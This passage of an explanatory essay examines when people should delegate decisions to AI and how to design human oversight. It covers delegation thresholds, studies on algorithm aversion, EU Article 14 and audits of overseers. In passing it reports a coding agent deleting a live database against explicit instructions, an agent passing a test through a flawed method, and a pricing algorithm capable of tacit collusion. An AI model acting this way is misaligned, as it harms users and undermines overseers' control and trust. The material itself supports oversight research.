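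People's statements can also be a poor guide to what they will do. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with an AI agent for 30 minutes. Beforehand, participants rated how involved they usually were when they worked with AI, on a scale from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (full human involvement). The researchers then rated how involved each participant was in the session. Of the 12 with less data-science expertise, seven were less involved than they had said and none was more. The eight experts' self-ratings were about right on average. The unfamiliar task may explain some of the gap, since participants had described their usual work.

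The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data did not show who had left. Without guidance, the agent would invent a stand-in for leaving, calculated from facts such as employees' working patterns, and then predict that stand-in from the same facts. The resulting model looked very accurate but could not predict who would leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 made this mistake, including four experts, and none of the 11 noticed.

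Participants who left more to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of what they produced. The researchers could assess the understanding of 18 participants. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, while the other eleven completed 76%. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but the graders did not rate their work more highly.

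Ma and colleagues also state in their summary that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The detailed results support this only weakly. Participants who understood their work better scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant with so few people. The researchers describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

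Whether the 11 flawed models were failures to retain agency depends on what the participants could have done themselves. One designer with little data-science experience stayed closely involved, spent the session asking the agent questions and built almost nothing. Another handed nearly everything over and produced a complete report that he could not explain. Neither result would have been much use to an employer, and both designers might have done best to delegate the task to a data scientist.

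## What should the design of human oversight take from this?

Whoever designs human oversight of an AI system decides which cases people handle, what they see and when they can step in. The designer can usually reduce failures to delegate by pushing people to hand over more decisions, or reduce failures to retain agency by pushing them to hand over fewer. To choose, the designer needs to know how much harm each error does, and one can do much more than the other. A clerk who insists on checking an invoice herself may waste ten minutes, but if she lets a program pay a fraudulent one, her company may never get the money back.

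### How sure should someone be before delegating?

Let *q* be the probability that a decision will turn out better if the clerk delegates it than if she keeps it. Let *R* be the cost of wrongly handing it over, and *D* the cost of wrongly keeping it. Then:

expected cost of delegating = (1 − *q*) × *R*

expected cost of keeping = *q* × *D*

Delegating has the lower expected cost when:

*q* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *D*)

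If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so she should delegate whenever delegating is more likely than not to be better. If wrongly delegating is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping the decision, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%.

The probability *q* measures how often delegating is better when it matters who decides, which is different from the program's accuracy. In the earlier example of the two funds, the program alone is right on 36% of occasions and the investor alone on 6%, so *q* is 36 out of 42, or about 86%. If the two errors were equally harmful, she should delegate, because *q* is above 50%. If wrongly delegating did nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping the decision, *q* would have to be above 90%, so she should keep the decision even though the program is right far more often than she is.

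A strong leaning towards keeping decisions can therefore be correct. We can estimate how unequal the harms would have to be to justify the leaning in the 2017 experiment. When good and bad advisors are equally common, signal detection theory gives the best cut-off as the one where:

*R* ÷ *D* = *e*^(*d′* × *c*)

With the values calculated earlier for gain trials (*d′* = 1.69 and *c* = 0.78), the ratio is about 3.7. Participants behaved roughly as if wrongly delegating a decision were 3.7 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, which would mean delegating only when they were at least 79% sure that it was right to do so. In a job where the harms were that unequal, failing to delegate nine times as often as failing to retain agency would have been about right. This estimate is rough because it uses group averages and treats all errors of one kind as equally bad.

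Wrongly handing over a decision is likely to do serious harm when nobody can undo the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation, call for stricter limits on delegation than reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

*R* can also be high if a system may do things its user never authorised. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze et al., 2026) describes a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting what it could change. Someone deciding whether to let such an agent fix a program would badly underestimate *R* if she considered only the harm a faulty program could do.

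A user's caution is one protection, but Yan and colleagues regard restricted permissions and separate working environments as the first line of defence. If an agent can reach only a copy of the database, its worst mistake may be no worse than having to do the work by hand. *R* then falls from, say, nine times *D* to the same as *D*, and the threshold falls from 90% to 50%. The organisation suffers less harm and can delegate more, even though the agent is no more accurate.

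The same formula can favour delegation. Unnecessary automatic braking may annoy a driver, but waiting for her to react could kill someone. If wrongly keeping control is nine times as bad as wrongly giving it up, the threshold for delegating is only 10%.

### When to take control back

A person supervising an agent has to keep revising her estimate of *q*. Yan and colleagues found that models that included an agent's recent mistakes predicted its next ones better than models that left them out, both for coding agents at work and for agents on a test with conflicting goals. These analyses were exploratory, and they tested the predictions for coding agents on only 52 mistakes in 78 work sessions.

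If an agent's mistakes cluster, perhaps because it builds on its own false claims, it makes sense to step in soon after seeing one. Not every algorithm works this way. The statistical model in the 2015 forecasting studies judged each student separately, so one bad forecast was little evidence that the next would be bad. An overseer therefore needs to know whether a system's mistakes tend to cluster, as well as how often it makes them.

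Yan and colleagues also developed a method for deciding when to take control and when to give it back. In simulations, it did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. But the simulations assumed that mistakes cluster and that checking reduces the clustering, so they do not show how well the method would work with real agents.

### Letting people adjust the algorithm's answer

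If people refuse to delegate because they want some control, a designer can give them a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in three studies. In the first, 288 people predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

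One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and only their own. A second group could change each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. The last group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. In the second study, the size of the permitted changes made little difference. Many people seem to need only a little control, which fits Estache and colleagues' finding that people accepted a random draw between their own answer and a partner's. A supplementary study found the same preference when the forecasts came from an earlier participant instead of a model, so here too people seem to have wanted control over both human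 and algorithmic advisors.

These studies show that letting people adjust a model's forecasts can reduce failures to delegate. They show less about failures to retain agency, because the model was usually the better choice. In the third study, people whose changes were limited did better in the long run than people who could change forecasts freely. But a limit prevents large corrections as well as large, harmful changes. With a 10-percentile limit, someone who can see that a forecast is 40 percentiles too high can only reduce the error to 30.

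*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants chose between a model's estimates and another person's. The two sets of estimates were almost identical, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. The chosen estimate became the participant's answer in one condition, while in the other participants could change it first.

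Participants chose the model in 66% of cases when they could not change the estimate they received, and letting them change it raised this share by 7 percentage points. However, the average error also rose, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, and on average their changes made the estimates slightly worse.

The 7-point increase shows that people were more willing to pick an algorithm over a person when they kept the final say. It doesn't show that fewer people failed to delegate, because nobody could choose to rely on their own forecast from the start.

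Sele and Chugunova also looked at the quarter of estimates that were furthest from the truth. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and made smaller changes to them. The researchers conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". That judgment is a little harsh, because participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so the largest errors probably concerned students whose results would have surprised anyone with those facts. A person can only be expected to catch a mistake if she has information the model wasn't given, or can reason better from the same information.

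Whether to allow adjustment depends on what people would do without it. Suppose a program gets 80% of cases right and an organisation's staff get 65%.

| Arrangement | Staff who use the program | Accuracy when they use it | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it unchanged or not at all | 40% | 80% | 71% |
| Use it and adjust its answers, or not at all | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Everyone must use it unchanged | 100% | 80% | 80% |

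In this example, letting staff make adjustments makes the program less accurate but the organisation more accurate, because more staff use the program. An organisation that can require everyone to use it would do better to forbid adjustments, unless staff have useful information of their own.

The pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues also found that people delegated more when they could override the algorithm. Delegation rates ranged from 45% to 86%, according to an abstract of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*. The algorithm could collude tacitly, which means keeping prices high without an agreement between firms. Yet prices were lower when the algorithm was available than when two people set them, whether or not participants could override it. Lower prices are good for customers but not for firms that hoped to collude. Delegation rates alone therefore do not show whether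 people got what they wanted from delegating, or how many of their decisions to delegate were mistakes.

### Deciding in advance who handles which cases

A designer can also set a rule that sends each case to a person or an AI, instead of letting the individual choose. This may help when people cannot tell which cases they are good at, as Fügener and colleagues found with images. The rule can still make both errors, but the designer can measure them and adjust the rule if one does more harm. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Jain and colleagues sent a sentence to human raters when the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. If wrongly leaving a sentence to the AI were especially harmful, they could raise that threshold to send more sentences to people.

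Where users still choose what to delegate, the designer can change what the AI is good at. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study AI systems that act without anyone reviewing their choices. They show mathematically that the most accurate system is not always the best one to delegate to, because a system's value depends on how well it handles the cases people give it.

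Their example is an agent that books flights. Suppose half of a user's trips are for business and half are personal. She books business trips well because she knows her company's rules. The agent cannot tell the two kinds of trip apart.

| | Business trips booked well | Personal trips booked well | Average alone | Average when each trip goes to whoever is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 90% | 50% | 70% | |
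| General agent | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Agent designed for personal trips | 30% | 90% | 60% | 90% |

The specialised agent is worse on its own but much more useful to someone who books her business trips herself. However, a failure to retain agency does more harm with the specialised agent, because handing it a business trip lowers the chance of a good booking by 60 percentage points, compared with 20 for the general agent. If the user wrongly handed over half her business trips, the two agents would be equally good for her, and if she handed over more than half, the general agent would be better. A designer who builds a specialised agent should therefore make very clear what it is for.

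Greenwood and colleagues point out another limit, which is that a person has to treat cases alike if she can't tell them apart. A driver may sensibly let her car drive itself on quiet roads without knowing that one of them has a hidden driveway where accidents happen, so she will delegate on that road when she shouldn't. If she became wary of all quiet roads, she would keep many decisions she should delegate. A warning about the driveway could remove both errors, but asking her to be more or less cautious cannot.

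Designers might try to find the best agent by releasing one, seeing where people use it and retraining it for those cases. Greenwood and colleagues found in simulations that this often works quite well but can miss the best design. In their main model, people correctly judge whether they or the agent would do better on each type of case, but the experiments in earlier sections suggest that many people would keep too many cases for themselves.

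### Thinking first, and knowing one's own accuracy

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice might stop them from accepting it automatically. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance. The effect on under-reliance is less clear, and people may be slow to give up an answer they have committed to. Confident teams in the quiz tournament sometimes kept a wrong answer when an AI offered the right one, but every team had to answer first, so we cannot tell whether answering first was the cause. In the re-arrest experiment, answering first improved how often people followed the AI but not their choice of when to follow it.

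Telling people how accurate they are should reduce failures to delegate among those who overrate themselves and failures to retain agency among those who underrate themselves. None of the experiments described here gave people this feedback and then counted both errors. The feedback would probably help more in tasks like the quiz bets than in the shapes task, where overconfidence explained little of the control premium.

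A single score may not help much either. The woman classifying photographs in the earlier example would learn from it that the AI was better overall, but not which group of photographs to classify herself.

Designers can also change what people see. Jain and colleagues gave each group of raters a different amount of help from the AI on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about. They measured the raters' accuracy separately for sentences the AI had judged correctly and sentences it had judged incorrectly.

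| Help shown to raters | Rater accuracy when the AI was right | Rater accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (not significantly different from no help) |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts reduced under-reliance the most but caused over-reliance. Showing them only the evidence reduced under-reliance without measurable harm when the AI was wrong. They may have checked the evidence more carefully because they had to reach a verdict themselves.

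With this help, sending the 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Some of the gain probably came from practice, because the raters with help worked later and some may have taken part before. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved enough to raise the overall accuracy without help to 90.3%. By then, showing raters the evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than no help at all. An organisation that tests its design only once, with new staff, may choose one that makes experienced staff less accurate.

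### How a human in the loop can make decisions worse

The errors so far came from people who misjudged themselves or the AI, or who liked control. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, shows that human oversight can do harm even if the overseer makes no such error. In her model, an organisation has an algorithm's prediction and must either act on it or let a human decide (which Xu calls "delegation"). The human knows something the algorithm doesn't, but wants something slightly different from what the organisation wants.

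One of Xu's examples is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. Suppose the agency assigns a loss of 7 to missing a child in danger and a loss of 3 to a needless investigation. As before, it should investigate whenever the chance of danger is above 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30%. A social worker has to do the investigating, so she prefers to investigate only above 60%. The algorithm gives a group of reports a 50% chance of danger. If the agency investigates all of them, the average loss is 1.5 per report.

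If the social worker decides, the result depends on how much she knows. Suppose that what she knows is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate.

| Estimate after adding what the worker knows | Reports she investigates | Average cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | None | 3.5 |
| 35% or 65% | Those at 65% | 1.75 |
| 20% or 80% | Those at 80% | 1.0 |

In the middle row, the worker knows a fair amount that the algorithm doesn't, yet the agency would do better without her because she ignores the reports at 35%, which it would want her to investigate. They agree about every report only in the last row, which is also the only row where her decision helps. Xu proves that, in general, letting the human decide is strictly better only if her information can change the decision and the organisation would agree with her whatever that information showed.

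A better algorithm can also raise the average cost. Suppose the worker's information is as strong as in the last row, and a new algorithm divides the reports equally into some with a 25% chance of danger and some with a 75% chance. In the 25% group, signs of danger now raise her estimate only to 57%, so she investigates none of those reports. The average cost rises from 1.0 to about 1.5. It would still be 1.25 if the agency made the decision itself whenever that was better.

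The model assumes two states of the world and two actions. It assumes that each side knows the other's preferences and how reliable the other's information is, and that both combine evidence perfectly. Xu proves that harmful cases exist whenever the two sides' cut-offs differ and the human's evidence is never conclusive, but not that they are common. The model leaves out other reasons for human oversight, such as having someone who can explain a decision to the family.

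Still, it suggests that before adding a human to the loop, a designer should ask what that person will know that the system doesn't, and whether the work burdens her in ways that would make her decide differently from the organisation. If investigations take up the social worker's evenings, giving her more time for them may do more good than improving the algorithm.

### What the EU requires, and what overseers can do

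Xu treats a 2021 draft of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a requirement that a human always decides. The final article is less strict. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

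These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency, to rely on a system too little. An overseer who rejected every recommendation would show no automation bias, but she would also reject the recommendations that were better than her own judgment. Training staff only to resist automation bias may lead them to reject too many recommendations.

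Being able to step in also helps little if the overseer can't tell when to do it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied this problem in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that an overseer can intervene in time only if she knows how the system works and fails, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it. They also think builders concentrate on pause buttons and approval prompts and neglect the rest.

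In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Someone who checked only final answers would have concluded that delegating this task was safe, even though the same method could give a wrong answer for another group of flies.

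Passi and Singh compare three ways of overseeing agents:

- *Checking afterwards* can reveal a bad method, but the records may be too long to read. They cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.
- *Watching during the work* allows earlier intervention, but the overseer has to keep up with the agent. One researcher relied on a simple graph of a fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier.
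- *Steering beforehand* means setting limits and giving instructions. The more the user has to spell out, the less work she saves by delegating.

The decision to delegate should account for the effort of oversight. If a task takes an hour to do and 50 minutes to specify and check, keeping it wastes only ten minutes, so *D* is small and the user should be reluctant to hand it over. A graph that makes a common mistake easy to spot could save most of those 50 minutes.

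The study did not count errors of delegation, and it followed a team whose job was to examine agents closely. Ordinary users would probably notice less. Passi and Singh want builders to make results easy to trace back to the steps that produced them, and employers to give overseers the time, training and authority to act. They warn that overseers may otherwise be there mainly to take the blame.

### What an overseer's record should contain

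An organisation can tell how well its overseers perform only if it measures both how often they accept wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. Suppose Eva and Frank each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Accepting a wrong one costs £500 and overriding a right one costs £20.

| | Eva | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 13.5% | 14% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 95 of 950 (10%) | 133 of 950 (14%) |
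| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Cost of unnecessary overrides | £1,900 | £2,660 |
| Cost of accepted mistakes | £5,000 | £21,500 |
| Total cost | £6,900 | £24,160 |

Eva and Frank override recommendations at almost the same rate, but Eva catches most of the mistakes, while Frank does no better than chance. Without any review, the mistakes would have cost £25,000, so Frank saves the organisation only £840.

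The organisation can't fill in this table from its ordinary records, but it can by mixing test cases with known answers into the real ones. Each overseer must see enough right and wrong recommendations for the organisation to measure the two error rates separately. With 50 wrong recommendations, a measured catch rate of 80% could still be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so small differences between overseers may be due to chance.

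The tests should look like ordinary work and be spread out over time. If half of the recommendations in a single session are wrong, overseers will soon become more suspicious than usual. A careful person should also be able to reach the correct answer from the information available, so a student whose exam result nobody could have predicted would be a poor test case. For agents, the tests should include right answers reached by a bad method, like the one from the fly experiment.

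These tests measure how people respond to recommendations. To judge whether they delegate well, the organisation also has to know how they perform alone. It could have overseers and the AI separately decide the same test cases, then compare their results for each type of case. It could then see which types each overseer should decide herself, and how often she keeps or delegates the wrong ones when she can choose.

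The record should show how serious each kind of error is as well as how often it happens, since a rise in unnecessary overrides may be worth accepting if it prevents a few disasters. It should also note how much work the overseer had at the time. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one person can reliably oversee without becoming too tired or making too many mistakes. An organisation could answer that for its own staff by checking how both error rates change as it gives them more agents to watch.
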